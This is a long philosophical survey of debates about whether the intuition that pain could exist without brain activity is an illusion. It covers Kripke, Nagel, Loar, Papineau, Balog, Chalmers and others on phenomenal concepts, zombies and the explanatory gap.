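Hill rejects Kripke's explanation even for heat. He thinks we can normally tell by introspection, fairly accurately, what we are imagining. If a woman says she is imagining heat without molecular motion, she probably is, and her only mistake is to think that such heat is possible. Soames makes a similar point with his dog Lilly.

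Doggett and Stoljar answer that some people must be wrong about what they imagine, whether Kripke or Hill is right. Many readers of Kripke now believe that they cannot imagine heat without molecular motion and never did, and that they were imagining something else that feels like heat. If Hill is right, they can imagine heat without molecular motion, so they are mistaken about what they imagine.

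Doggett and Stoljar also report that heat without molecular motion used to seem possible to them and no longer does. Kripke's explanation predicts this change, because they have learned to distinguish heat from what feels like heat. If mixed content were the cause, they argue, it should still seem possible to them, because they could still imagine the mixed case, though they would know not to trust the impression.

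Hill's account of conceiving offers a partial answer. He holds that people take a case to be possible only if they have no scientific reason to think otherwise. The impression that heat could exist without molecular motion should then fade as they learn physics, even if they can still imagine it. But this answer makes it harder to explain why C-fibre firing without pain still seems possible to people who think science supports identifying the two.

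### Whether any version of the explanation can work

Doggett and Stoljar end with an argument against every version of Nagel's proposal. The two kinds of imagination are either two kinds of act or two kinds of content, and either we cannot combine them at all or we cannot combine them reliably. Doggett and Stoljar have already argued against three of the four resulting views. The fourth is that we cannot combine commonsense and theoretical content at all, which is clearly false, because anyone who thinks that aspirin relieves her headache by blocking an enzyme has combined them.

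The argument assumes that the illusion must come from combining the two kinds of imagination. But it may come from using one without the other, which we can do because they are independent. Someone can picture a body whose C-fibres are firing without imagining a pain, and she could do so even if the firing were pain. Doggett and Stoljar may be right that imagining a zombie takes only perceptual imagination, but Nagel's explanation would still apply.

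Nagel describes the illusion in much this way in his 1998 lecture. He says that we conceive of the body from outside and the mind from inside, see no necessary connection, and are tempted to conclude that there is none. The two ways of conceiving are so different that we would probably miss a connection even if it existed. Nagel contrasts this with the claim that the number 379 has parents, where we see a contradiction because a number can't be anyone's child. We see no such contradiction in the case of mind and body. We only fail to see a connection, which is little evidence that there is none.

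Nagel also gives a better reason to distrust one form of the intuition, that the experience could occur without the brain state. Suppose that tasting a cigar is necessarily connected with a certain state of the brain. Anyone who sympathetically imagines the taste puts herself in a conscious state like tasting it, so her brain must enter a corresponding state, although she is not aware of this. She might think she was imagining the taste without the brain state whether the connection was necessary or contingent, so she cannot use the imagining to find out which it is.

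This reason doesn't apply in the same way to behaviour. A person can imagine a toothache sympathetically while sitting still, and she can notice that she is doing so. People also hide real pains and pretend to have others. We therefore have evidence that pain and pain behaviour can each occur without the other, even if imagining the perfect actor is not evidence. But a careful behaviourist will say that ordinary pretenders have different dispositions from people in pain, since they would stop groaning if someone paid them enough. A critic does have to appeal to the perfect actor to answer her, so Doggett and Stoljar's objection still has some force.

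### Barnes's objection

The philosopher Gordon Barnes objected in 2002 that Hill's explanation leads to scepticism about what is possible. As Pereira reports it, Hill tacitly relies on what Barnes calls the Principle of Explanatory Defeat. On this principle, being able to conceive of a situation is no evidence that it is possible if the best explanation of why we can conceive of it does not imply that it is possible. Barnes argues that this would discredit everything we conceive about sensory states, including possibilities that nobody wants to give up. For example, we can conceive of Jones having his toothache an hour later, but that would presumably be no evidence that he could have had it then.

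Barnes also complains that Hill merely insists on a familiar feature of our concepts of sensation. When someone judges that she is in pain, the pain itself typically both justifies the judgement and makes it true. That feature sets "pain" apart from "C-fibre firing", but a further argument is needed to show that it makes the intuition unreliable.

Hill had already tried to limit this scepticism in his 1997 paper. He says that his explanation discredits only what he calls a posteriori modal intuitions, which people tend to get wrong when they lack the relevant science. The intuition about Jones's later toothache would presumably not be discredited, since no scientific discovery is likely to show that the toothache was impossible. Hill admits that modal scepticism deserves more attention than he gives it.

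The restriction helps, but the dispute is partly about where it applies. A dualist will say that the intuition about zombies does not depend on a lack of scientific knowledge, because the zombie has all the physical properties that science could discover in us. Hill can include it among the discredited intuitions only if neuroscience could show that pain is C-fibre firing in the way that chemistry showed that water is H2O. Pereira defends Hill by pointing out that two concepts may pick out one property. This shows that the identity could be true, but it does not answer Barnes's question about how much else the explanation would discredit.

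### Whether imagining is evidence of possibility at all

Byrne accepts much of the scepticism that worries Barnes. He argues that imaginability is no guide to possibility, even when only one kind of imagination is involved. If he is right, an identity theorist can admit that we imagine C-fibre firing without pain, and does not need Nagel's footnote to deny that it is possible.

Byrne first argues against the philosopher W. D. Hart's view that imagination gives us knowledge of what is merely possible in the way that perception gives us knowledge of what is actual. We see a donkey because it reflects light into our eyes, but a merely possible talking donkey doesn't do anything. Perception also presents things as actual, so by analogy imagination should present them as possible. Byrne denies that it does, because someone who visualises a purple polar bear on an ice floe imagines that there is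 such a bear, not merely that there could be.

Byrne then argues that we can imagine impossibilities. Suppose someone at an exhibition of ice sculptures sees a wooden table covered in frost and takes it to be made of ice. If Kripke is right, that table could not have been made of ice, yet she seemed to see that it was. Byrne thinks that visualising uses the same kind of mental representation as seeing, so she should also be able to visualise the table as made of ice. *Conceivability and possibility* (Berto and Schoonen 2017) cites neuroimaging evidence that visual imagery activates about 90 per cent of the brain areas that visual perception does.

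Learning that the table is wooden would not obviously stop her. People who learn that a spider the size of an elephant would collapse under its own weight can still imagine one attacking a city. Byrne admits this falls short of proof, but he sees no argument on the other side. He does think imagination can be useful when we keep it consistent with the facts. For example, someone can find out whether the movers could have carried a piano upstairs by imagining them turning it on the landing, provided she gets the sizes right.

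The philosopher Peter Kung distinguishes what an imaginer pictures from what she assigns to the image. Someone who imagines the Philadelphia Eagles winning their first Super Bowl may picture a green field and a brown, oblong ball. She assigns, rather than pictures, the facts that it is Sunday and that the game is the Super Bowl. Kung holds that pictured content is evidence of possibility, but that assigned content is not evidence by itself, because we can assign almost anything, including impossibilities.

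Berto and Schoonen reach a similar conclusion through a dilemma. If mental images represent only by resembling things, we can imagine too few situations for us to learn much about what is possible. If we can also label parts of an image, we can imagine more situations, but these include impossible ones, since we can label an image of an ice table as this very table, which is made of wood. Conceiving of a situation in words doesn't help either, because we can understand a contradiction such as "this table is round and not round".

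A picture of a zombie's brain looks just like a picture of Jones's brain, so whoever imagines the zombie has to assign it the lack of experience. They also have to assign it a match with Jones in every physical detail, because nobody could picture that. By Kung's standard, imagining a zombie is therefore at most weak evidence that zombies are possible. The same goes for imagining Jones's toothache without C-fibre firing. The imaginer may bring on something like the toothache in herself, but she has to assign the absence of the firing.

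This would not refute Kripke's own argument if, as Byrne thinks, that argument rests on an intuition rather than on imagination. It also doesn't explain why the intuition is so persistent. It is just as easy to imagine that a wooden table was made of ice, yet few people who accept Kripke's view of tables still feel that it could have been.

### The concept Nagel thinks we lack

In his 1998 lecture, Nagel attributes the persistence of the intuition to our concepts. He thinks that the mental and the physical are necessarily connected, but that our present concepts don't let us see how. He believes that zombies are impossible, even though their description contains no hidden contradiction and reasoning with our present concepts therefore cannot rule them out.

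Nagel compares the concept of experience with the old concept of sound. Before people knew that sounds are waves, they would not have understood what it meant for a sound to have microscopic parts. They could easily have concluded that sounds cannot have such parts, although their concept merely left no obvious room for the idea. Nagel suspects that we make the same mistake about experience. He admits that experience is harder, because identifying pain with a brain state must include what pain is like, whereas physicists could identify sounds with waves and leave aside what sounds are like to hear, which belongs to our perception of them.

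Nagel conjectures that pain has three essential aspects: its feeling, its physiology and its functional role. The feeling and the physiology necessitate each other, and each necessitates the functional role. But the role necessitates neither of them, just as a liquid could resemble water without being H2O. A mechanism built completely differently inside could therefore be in a state that functions like pain but is not pain. Nagel thinks it is almost certainly impossible for a being with electronic circuitry instead of a brain to have an inner life just like ours. This claim goes well beyond his argument about imagination, because that argument would apply equally if a computational state necessitated the feeling.

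Nagel says that to understand the connection, we would need a third concept that entails both the mental and the physical descriptions and isn't just the two joined together. Scientists would have to introduce it in a theory with real laws, as they did with the electromagnetic field. Someone with that concept could watch a brain at work and understand that this is what tasting chocolate looks like from outside. Nagel doesn't say what the concept would be, and he calls such a solution "literally unimaginable" at present.

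Nagel's reasons for believing in a necessary connection are therefore indirect. Mental events have physical causes and effects, and there seems to be no mental difference without a physical difference. He thinks such a systematic connection must have an explanation, and that saying only that the physical necessitates the mental does not explain it. He would regard the property dualist's contingent law of nature as another sign that we are missing something, but a dualist who accepts that some laws have no further explanation need not agree.

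## Concepts of experience as the source of the illusion

Nagel thinks we lack the concept that would show us how experience and the brain fit together, but many physicalists think the concepts we already have can explain why the two seem separable. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that a person acquires by having the experience and applies to herself without inference. Jones uses one when he thinks "it's that ache again". These physicalists hold that Jones's concept and a neuroscientist's concept of a certain brain state are very different concepts of the same property, and that we mistake the two concepts for two properties.

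Stoljar named this proposal the phenomenal concept strategy. Chalmers (2006) argues in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* that it fails, but considers it perhaps the most attractive reply open to a physicalist. If it worked, it would explain in physical terms why there seems to be a gap, though we would still have no direct physical explanation of experience.

### Loar's recognitional concepts

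The standard version comes from Brian Loar's "Phenomenal States" (1990). Loar compares phenomenal concepts with the concepts we use to recognise things we may know little about. A walker may notice an unusual cactus and later recognise others as "one of those", without knowing the plant's name or anything about its biology. Her concept is a disposition to recognise the kind. A botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same kind, and neither could discover by reasoning alone that they are thinking of the same plant.

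The walker recognises the cactus by the visual experience it gives her, and the plant gives her that experience only contingently. This is like Kripke's account of heat. Loar thinks phenomenal concepts are different. When Jones recognises his toothache, the feeling he refers to is also his mode of presentation of it. He doesn't rely on a further sensation that the ache causes in him, so his concept has no contingent mode of presentation.

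Loar holds that such a concept can still refer to a physical property. If a certain brain state triggers Jones's disposition, his concept can refer to that state whatever he believes about brains. Because he applies the concept directly, no description of neurons entails that it applies. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet call such concepts purely recognitional. The concept of red isn't purely recognitional, since our judgements about what is red depend partly on our beliefs about the lighting. Jones's concept of his ache has no such links to his other concepts. However much he learns about the brain, he can always think that all of it might be true and this feeling still be absent.

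Loar can accept the first eight steps of Kripke's argument, including the claim that the explanation for heat does not apply to pain. But he denies the principle, which White later used to defend Kripke, that a true identity can be a posteriori only if one of its terms picks out its object by a contingent property. If that principle is false, "pain is C-fibre firing" can be necessary and a posteriori even though neither concept works as "heat" does. Kripke left room for another explanation of why the identity seems contingent, and Loar's explanation is that the two concepts are independent.

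The independence of the concepts directly explains only why the identity is not a priori and why we find no contradiction in the idea of a zombie. To get from there to the intuition of contingency, we need something like Hill's claim that people take such a case to be possible if they know of no scientific reason against it. (Why the intuition survives in people who think they do have such a reason is a separate problem.)

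### An argument for the premise Loar denies

In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau considers an argument for White's principle that uses Bealer's notion of semantic stability. A concept is semantically stable if its reference doesn't depend on how the actual world turns out to be. "Water" is unstable, because if the colourless liquid in rivers had turned out to be some other compound, XYZ, "water" would have referred to XYZ. "Electron", "garden" and "baseball" seem to be stable.

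In the familiar examples of a posteriori necessity, at least one of the concepts is unstable. We need chemistry to learn that water is H2O because we need chemistry to learn what "water" refers to. But "pain" seems stable, since it could hardly have turned out to refer to something other than pain. "Nociceptive activity", the firing of nerve cells that signal injury, seems stable too. Someone who has both concepts should then be able to tell by reasoning alone whether pain is nociceptive activity. Since nobody can do this, the identity is false according to this argument.

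Papineau looks for other a posteriori necessities that don't involve unstable concepts. "Cicero is Tully" may be one, and so may the identity between red, as we think of it when we see it, and a certain way of reflecting light. His opponents reply that a closer analysis would show these concepts to be unstable. Papineau isn't persuaded, but he grants for the sake of argument that identities between experiences and brain states are the only such necessities. He thinks we should expect this exception because phenomenal concepts are peculiar, in that we use an experience, or an imagined version of it, to refer to that experience.

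That is a better answer than simply insisting on an exception. But it works only if someone can use an experience to refer to that same experience and still not know what it is. Whether this is possible depends on how concepts of experience work.

### Concepts that contain the experience

In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. Someone can refer to the word "zymurgy" by putting it in quotation marks, without knowing what it means or where it comes from. He proposed that a phenomenal concept has the form "the experience: —", where the thinker fills the blank with an experience she is having or an imaginative recreation of one. If the experience is a brain state, a brain state fills the blank, but she need not know that it is one.

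Papineau now thinks this was wrong, partly because he cannot say where the general concept of experience in the formula comes from. If we form it by noticing what particular experiences have in common, we must already be able to think about particular experiences, which is the ability the formula was supposed to explain. If it comes instead from our everyday theory of the mind, it presumably includes the idea that experiences affect behaviour. Saying that this experience has no effects would then be self-contradictory. Papineau thinks the statement may well be false, but he sees no contradiction in it.

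His revised account starts from perception. Someone who sees a bird in her garden stores a sensory template, a pattern that later sightings reactivate and that she can also activate in imagination. She attaches information to the template, and what she is thinking about depends partly on the sort of information she carries over from one occasion to the next. If she carries over that it is missing a claw, she is thinking of that particular bird. If she carries over that it eats seeds, she may be thinking of the species. If she carries over that it goes fuzzy when she is tired and stops when she closes her eyes, she is thinking of her visual experience. On this account, a phenomenal concept is an ordinary perceptual template used to think about experience.

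*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) defends a constitutional account that stays closer to the quotation model. When someone applies a phenomenal concept to an experience she is having, the experience is part of the concept as it occurs in her thought, and this is why the concept refers to that kind of experience. Most concepts don't refer in this way. A thought can be about water whichever neurons make it up, as long as it has the right causal connections to water. Thoughts about past pains or other people's pains need not contain a pain, but Balog thinks they depend on thoughts that do.

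Papineau and Balog disagree about what the experience contributes to the concept. On Papineau's revised account, the concept refers to an experience because its function is to collect information about that experience. If we had evolved to store this information in the words of some inner language, those words would refer to experiences for the same reason, without feeling like anything. Papineau sees nothing wrong with this result. Balog's account rules it out, because she holds that the experience itself fixes the reference. She also uses the presence of the experience to explain why we seem to know our own pains so intimately.

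### One identity worked through

Suppose that at six o'clock, while his tooth aches, Jones thinks "this feeling is nociceptive activity".

On Balog's account, the left side of the thought contains the ache. The ache determines which feeling Jones means and presents it to him by the way it hurts. Because he uses no description, analysing his concept would reveal nothing about cells or injuries. On Papineau's revised account, the left side is a sensory template to which Jones attaches facts about the ache itself, such as that it fades when he is distracted. If he instead attached the fact that there is a cavity, he would be thinking about his tooth.

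The right side is a theoretical concept, which Jones could have learned from a textbook while in no pain. It connects to other things he knows, for example that certain cells fire when tissue is damaged, that an electrode can record this firing and that an anaesthetic can stop it. The concept doesn't contain any nociceptive activity, and he can think with it without feeling any pain.

If the identity is true, the left side of Jones's thought contains an instance of what the right side describes. But Jones cannot learn this by comparing the two concepts. He needs evidence, such as the finding that the activity starts and stops with the ache. He can also deny the identity without contradicting himself. Nothing he knows a priori prevents him from applying the right-hand concept and withholding the left-hand one, which is how he supposes that the activity occurs without the feeling.

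Balog uses the same features to explain Levine's explanatory gap. Jones knows his ache by how it feels, independently of what it does, so an account of what the neurons do leaves him wondering why the ache feels the way it does. His evidence also fits the property dualist's view that a law of nature links two distinct properties. Balog accepts this and claims only that the puzzle would arise even if there were just one property.

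### Whether a direct concept should show what it refers to

In "Deconstructing New Wave Materialism" (2001), Terence Horgan and John Tienson use Loar's account in a three-premise argument against physicalism. If Jones's concept of his ache doesn't pick it out by a contingent property, they argue, then having the concept should let him know what the ache is.

1. When Jones thinks of his ache with a phenomenal concept, he thinks of it otherwise than as a physical or functional property.
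2. When he thinks of it in this way, he thinks of it directly, as it is in itself.
3. If someone thinks of a property as it is in itself, and otherwise than as a physical or functional property, then it is not a physical or functional property.

The objection concludes that the ache is neither physical nor functional. It has some appeal, because when we fail to recognise something, it is usually because we know it only from the outside. The ancients could think about water without realising that it was H2O because they knew it by its look and taste. Loar agrees that this explanation does not apply to Jones.

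A physicalist can reply that "as it is in itself" may mean only that Jones refers to the ache without relying on a contingent property. Loar accepts premise 2 in this sense, but then premise 3 has little to support it. A child can name a stone by pointing at it, without learning what the stone is made of. Brian McLaughlin replied to Horgan and Tienson along these lines, arguing that phenomenal concepts refer directly but reveal nothing about the essential nature of what they refer to. A person can also think of something without thinking of it as physical, and still not think of it as non-physical.

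The phrase may instead mean that Jones grasps the essence of the ache. Premise 3 is then much more plausible, but premise 2 becomes the thesis of revelation, that having an experience, or thinking of it with a phenomenal concept, reveals its essence. If revelation is true and an experience is essentially a pattern of nerve firings, anyone who has the experience and attends to it should find this out.

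Kripke holds that pain must feel like pain, which makes the feeling essential to it. But pain may also have essential features that we don't feel, as Nagel conjectures about its physiology. So Kripke's view doesn't establish revelation, the stronger claim that introspection shows us pain's whole essence. The physicalist has to reject only revelation.

Trogdon argues in *Revelation and Physicalism* that even revelation does not directly refute physicalism, at least on a plausible reconstruction of the argument, but he thinks it may do so indirectly by undermining the phenomenal concept strategy. That strategy explains the gap by what our concepts leave out. If phenomenal concepts reveal the nature of experiences, as revelation holds, it is less clear that they leave anything out.

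Some physicalists reject revelation and everything like it. According to Balog, Janet Levin thinks physicalists should deny even that phenomenal concepts make the experience present to us in a special way, because the only support for that idea comes from intuitions they have already explained away. Balog doesn't go that far. She thinks Jones's knowledge of his ache is substantial, and that it reveals what the ache is in one sense but not in another. He learns what the ache is like, which, if physicalism is true, is a physical property that he grasps under a non-physical concept. But he doesn't learn that the ache is physical, because he doesn't analyse it in physical terms. Ned Block makes the same point when he says that acquaintance doesn't reveal the essence of an experience under every conceptualisation of it.

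Balog suggests that physicalists and dualists could both describe acquaintance as the presence of the experience in the thought, without appealing to essences. Levine objects that being physically present in a thought is not the same as being present to the thinker. A written word contains ink, for example, but reading it doesn't make someone aware of the ink's chemistry. Balog answers that the state in Jones's thought is an ache, so there is something it is like to have that thought. This is plausible, but her explanation then depends on the state having a feel, which is what we could not explain in physical terms.

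### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers turns this difficulty into a general argument against the strategy. Let P be the complete microphysical truth. Let C be the claim that we have whatever psychological feature the physicalist appeals to, such as concepts that contain the states they refer to. Let E describe our epistemic situation, which for Chalmers includes which of our beliefs about experience are true and whether they are justified and substantive. The physicalist needs P to explain C and C to explain E. By "explain" Chalmers means making it transparent why something is so, as chemistry does for the boiling of water.

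If we can conceive of a zombie that lacks feature C, then C is not physically explained, and there is a gap between the brain and our phenomenal concepts like the one between the brain and experience. To avoid this, a physicalist can describe C without mentioning experience. She can say, for example, that people have introspective concepts of some of their inner states and apply them without using any description. A zombie presumably has such concepts too.

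But if a zombie would have the feature, Chalmers argues, C doesn't explain our epistemic situation, because the zombie isn't in that situation. His main example is Frank Jackson's character Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. After leaving the room, her zombie twin can also sort red things by sight and know "I am in this state now". But Chalmers thinks the twin gains no substantive knowledge of what seeing red is like, because there is nothing it is like for her. If the twin has the same kind of concept as Mary, that kind of concept doesn't explain what Mary learns.

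Chalmers also gives a shorter version that doesn't need the two cases separately.

1. We can conceive of P without E.
2. If we can, then we can conceive of P without C, or of C without E.
3. If we can conceive of P without C, then P does not explain C.
4. If we can conceive of C without E, then C does not explain E.
5. So P does not explain C, or C does not explain E.

Chalmers relies only on a link between conceivability and transparent explanation, which he says physicalists of this kind usually accept. His argument does not assume that zombies are possible. He concludes that the strategy gives physicalism no support, but not that physicalism is false.

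Chalmers thinks every account so far either fails to explain what Mary learns or assumes what it needed to explain. To test the quotation model, he imagines building a system in which a neural state N can become part of a more complex state of the form "that state: N". We would expect the system to register that it is in that state. But if we replaced N with a state that had the same function and a different intrinsic character, we would not expect the system to notice. Such an account can be given in physical terms but doesn't explain what Mary learns, and Chalmers thinks Papineau's account has this problem. If we instead specify from the start that N is an experience, Mary's knowledge is easier to explain, but we have assumed what we needed to explain. He puts Loar's account in this second group, because Loar doesn't say how a neural state could present itself to anyone without a contingent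 mode of presentation.

Balog imagines "Yogis" who can recognise some of their own brain states directly, although those states don't feel like anything. Chalmers allows that there could be such people, but he says that a Yogi who entered a new brain state would learn at most that this sort of state is this sort of state, whereas Mary learns something substantial about red. If he is right, the ability to recognise a state directly isn't enough to explain Mary's discovery.

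John Perry and others compare phenomenal concepts instead with "now" and "I". Someone could know every objective fact about the world and still not know what time it is now. Chalmers replies that this kind of ignorance depends on one's perspective. He could know all the objective facts and still not know that he is David Chalmers, but nobody else who knew those facts could be ignorant of this in the same way. In contrast, anyone who had never seen colours could be ignorant of what it is like for Mary to see a tomato. The comparison explains why physical knowledge can leave something out, but the ignorance it explains seems different from not knowing what an experience is like.

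### Whether explanation requires inconceivability

One reply is that we can explain one thing by another even if we can conceive of the first without the second. Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that even the facts about water don't follow a priori from the facts about molecules, yet nobody thinks water is unexplained. Chalmers disagrees about water. He adds that even if they are right, we can form a clear positive idea of a zombie but not of "zombie-water", a liquid that is molecule for molecule like water but isn't water.

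Chalmers also points out that this reply may apply to the original gap between the brain and experience. If a physical explanation requires only an identity, and not a transparent connection, then that gap needn't worry a physicalist either. She would no longer need phenomenal concepts to account for it, though she could still use them to explain why zombies seem conceivable.

### Carruthers and Veillet: zombies share our situation

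Carruthers and Veillet accept that a zombie would have phenomenal concepts if we describe these concepts from the outside, as isolated concepts that people apply to some of their perceptual states. They deny that the zombie's epistemic situation would differ from ours.

Carruthers and Veillet draw an analogy with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes is XYZ instead of H2O. When Oscar on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth say "water is refreshing", they are talking about different liquids, but both are right, and Chalmers agrees that they share an epistemic situation. Carruthers and Veillet say that Mary and Zombie Mary share one too, since they learn the same amount about different things. Mary learns about a phenomenal state, while Zombie Mary learns about a "schmenomenal" state, Chalmers's word for whatever has the same role in a zombie without feeling like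 anything.

Chalmers answers that when we conceive of a zombie, we conceive of a being whose inner life is far poorer than ours, not one with an equally good substitute. He imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in some sense that goes beyond functioning, and thinks the one who says no is right. Carruthers and Veillet reply that the zombies would be arguing about schmenomenal states, which they do have. They also say that zombies' lives are still dreadful, because nothing they have feels like anything, even though their beliefs are as good as ours. In their view, if Chalmers includes the feel itself in our epistemic situation, he is requiring the strategy to explain consciousness, when it was only supposed to explain why zombies seem conceivable and why there seems to be a gap.

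Carruthers and Veillet then add an argument of their own. Zombie Jones can think "someone could be physically just like me and lack this", where "this" expresses his isolated concept of one of his own perceptual states. He too will say there is an explanatory gap. His isolated concept can explain why he thinks so, but experience can't, because he has none. Since Jones reasons the same way, they conclude that Jones's isolated concept explains his thoughts as well. They think this explanation works even if the zombie's concept refers to nothing, since a child's belief in Santa Claus can explain why he behaves well.

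This argument is strongest as an explanation of the intuition of contingency. The intuition is an inclination to believe something, and a zombie would presumably have an inclination that led to the same words and reasoning. We can therefore explain it without first explaining how Mary's knowledge differs from Zombie Mary's. Chalmers comes close to granting this when he allows that an account of our concepts might explain why our physical and phenomenal beliefs are inferentially disconnected, and perhaps why we believe in a gap. But he says that the case against physicalism starts from what we know about experience, not merely from what we believe about it, so explaining the beliefs doesn't refute it. Carruthers and Veillet haven't shown that Zombie Mary knows as much as Mary, because that depends on what a zombie's concepts refer to and on whether feeling a state changes what one knows about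 it.

They draw a cautious conclusion and a bolder one. The cautious conclusion is that arguments from zombies and from the gap no longer support dualism, though dualism may still be true. The bolder one is that there is nothing more to phenomenal concepts than the outside description, and that experiences are simply perceptual states with a certain kind of content. The first doesn't imply the second, because a dualist could agree that Jones's isolated concept explains why he finds zombies conceivable and still hold that the concept refers to a non-physical property.

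### Balog: one fact under two descriptions

Balog accepts what Chalmers says about Mary and both of the results he presents as damaging. She thinks he overlooks that we can describe the feature C either in phenomenal terms, by saying that Jones's concept contains an ache, or in physical terms, by saying that one neural state is part of another. The phenomenal description explains why Jones knows so well what his ache is like, but no physical theory makes it transparent why that description is true. The physical description follows from the physical facts, but it doesn't explain what Jones knows.

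If physicalism is true, the phenomenal and physical descriptions state the same fact. Balog argues that whether one fact transparently explains another can depend on how we describe them. If so, an explanatory gap need not reflect a gap in the world. The new gap arises for the same reason as the original one, since we are again using a phenomenal concept on one side and a physical concept on the other.

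Chalmers anticipates a reply of this kind. He says that physicalists who already have grounds for thinking such gaps are harmless don't need a theory of phenomenal concepts, and that the theory won't provide grounds to those who lack them. Balog answers that the theory explains how dualists' inference could be mistaken despite its appeal, which a mere denial would not do. She admits that it does this only if we can coherently suppose that a purely physical world contains experiences. But she says dualists also make an assumption when they rule this out by appealing to the principle that gaps in explanation reveal gaps in the world. She calls the result a stalemate.

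Balog's *Illuminati, zombies and metaphysical gridlock* describes the other half of the stalemate using illuminati, which are purely physical creatures that have experiences. If the dualist's principles are true a priori, illuminati are as inconceivable as a married bachelor. But Balog finds no contradiction in the idea that each experience is identical with some physical or functional state. Because our concepts of experience are independent of our physical concepts, we can't rule out either zombies or illuminati.

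Balog's reply therefore shows how we could have the intuition in a purely physical world, but it doesn't prove that the intuition is an illusion. Someone who already thinks that experiences are non-physical can accept almost everything she says about how the concepts work. Chalmers, a dualist, has defended a constitutional account.

Balog doesn't expect experiments to settle the dispute between physicalism and dualism, because both predict the same observations. She thinks we have to compare them as wholes, by how simple they are and how much they explain. Papineau and Barry Loewer argue that physicalism accounts better for mental causation. If every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, a dualist must say either that Jones's ache doesn't make him hold his jaw or that the movement has two sufficient causes. Part of Chalmers's argument for dualism is that linking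 conceivability to possibility gives the most satisfying account of what possibility is.

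## Why the intuition persists in people who accept physicalism

Papineau thinks the argument from mental causation settles the question in favour of physicalism, but he grants that identifying experiences with brain states seems absurd. Sundström (2008), in *Is the mystery an illusion?*, quotes Papineau's remark in *Thinking about Consciousness* that "something stops us really believing" the identification. Papineau includes professed materialists among those who have this difficulty.

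Most identities don't seem absurd for long. Someone who knows no chemistry may find it absurd that water is a collection of tiny molecules, but it stops seeming absurd once she learns that the molecules are there and explain how water behaves. Sundström says the same about Superman and Clark Kent, who are hard to think of as one man only until we see the evidence. But many philosophers who accept the evidence for physicalism still feel that pain and brain activity could each occur without the other.

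### Forming the thought and continuing to feel its pull

In *Using Phenomenal Concepts to Explain Away The Intuition of Contingency*, Shea divides the physicalist's task in two. First, physicalists have to explain how people can think that a brain state might occur without the experience. Having two concepts of the same state is enough for this, as when Jones wonders whether his ache is nociceptive activity. Second, they have to explain why the thought still appeals to people who have good evidence that it is false. Having two concepts does not explain this, because people also have separate concepts of water and H2O, but the thought that one could occur without the other does not keep its appeal in the same way.

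Shea accepts that some of the resistance comes from not yet having the correct theory of consciousness. But that kind of ignorance has made people resist identities throughout the history of science, so it can't explain why this one is especially hard to accept. Not knowing which brain state pain is doesn't explain the difficulty either. Sundström points out that if we had good evidence that Superman was somebody in a football stadium, we would not be puzzled merely because we couldn't say who.

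A common suggestion is that the intuition persists because we can deduce the facts about water from the physical facts, but not the facts about pain. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, doubts this explanation. We can't deduce from the physical facts that today is Tuesday either, but people who know what day it is don't feel that something remains unexplained. He thinks that identities need no explanation. It makes sense to ask why Mark Twain had two names, but not why he was Samuel Clemens.

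Levine holds that pain and C-fibre firing seem separable because we can't explain why the firing hurts. Papineau holds the reverse, that we ask why the firing hurts only because we still think of the pain as something extra that the firing produces, and that a person who fully believed the identity would have nothing left to ask. This doesn't seem to answer Levine's puzzle about the aliens with hydraulic nerves, since someone could be certain that pain is a physical state and still not know whether the aliens are in that state. But Papineau may be right about why we feel that something is missing.

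### Papineau's intuition of distinctness

Papineau thinks that convinced physicalists still feel that pain isn't nociceptive activity. He calls this the intuition of distinctness. He thinks "contingency" is the wrong word for it, because to find an identity contingent is to think that it holds but might not have held. Someone who believes that Cicero and Tully were two men will naturally think that one could have existed without the other. On his view, zombies seem possible in the same way, because pain already seems to be something in addition to what happens in the brain.

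Papineau also has a technical reason for avoiding the word. He argues that an identity we accept can seem contingent only if we read one of its terms as referring to something else in other possible worlds. We can read "Cicero" this way, as "the greatest Roman orator", but he thinks "pain" has no such reading. Soames would presumably reject this argument, because he thinks he can conceive of his dog Lilly herself not being an animal. Even if the argument fails, pain could still seem distinct from brain activity.

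Papineau finds two signs that materialists don't fully believe their own view. First, they say that brain processes "generate" experiences or "give rise to" them. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is distinct from the fire, but nobody would say that H2O gives rise to water. Second, zombies strike materialists as possible, at least at first. People who know that Cicero is Tully can hardly make sense of the idea that Cicero might have existed without Tully. Papineau argues that if materialists were equally sure that pain is C-fibre firing, they should find zombies just as absurd.

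These signs may show less than Papineau claims. He says that he knows the Earth is moving but can't help feeling that the ground beneath him is still. Nobody would conclude from this that he only half believes in astronomy. A physicalist may likewise believe physicalism completely and still feel inclined to deny it, and that inclination is what needs explaining.

### The antipathetic fallacy

Papineau explains the intuition by what it feels like to think about an experience. When Jones thinks "this ache is nociceptive activity", thinking "this ache" feels something like having a toothache, but thinking "nociceptive activity" doesn't hurt. The physical description therefore seems to leave the pain out, and Jones easily concludes that it must describe something else.

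That conclusion doesn't follow, because the description leaves the pain out only in the sense that using the description doesn't cause pain. Most thoughts don't produce what they are about. Thinking about measles, for example, doesn't give anyone measles. Papineau calls the mistake the antipathetic fallacy. In the pathetic fallacy, people attribute feelings to inanimate things, whereas here they refuse to attribute feelings to brains that have them. Loar gave a similar explanation, saying it is as though we expected our thoughts to resemble what they are about.

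The London Review of Books' review of Papineau's *Thinking about Consciousness* complained that the intuition doesn't go away when someone points out the mistake. Papineau can accept this, since he suspects that the intuition comes from a deep feature of our minds and would outlast the general acceptance of materialism. But people usually stop drawing a conclusion once they see that it doesn't follow. If the intuition survives in people who understand the fallacy, it is more like a visual illusion than bad reasoning, and something must keep producing it.

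In *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, Robinson denies that the intuition involves a fallacy and offers an alternative explanation compatible with dualism.

### Whether thoughts about experience feel different

Shea objects that there is no general difference in feeling between the two kinds of concept. He argues that a difference between one particular pair would not be enough, because "water" and "H2O" may also feel different to think with, yet they don't leave us with a lasting intuition.

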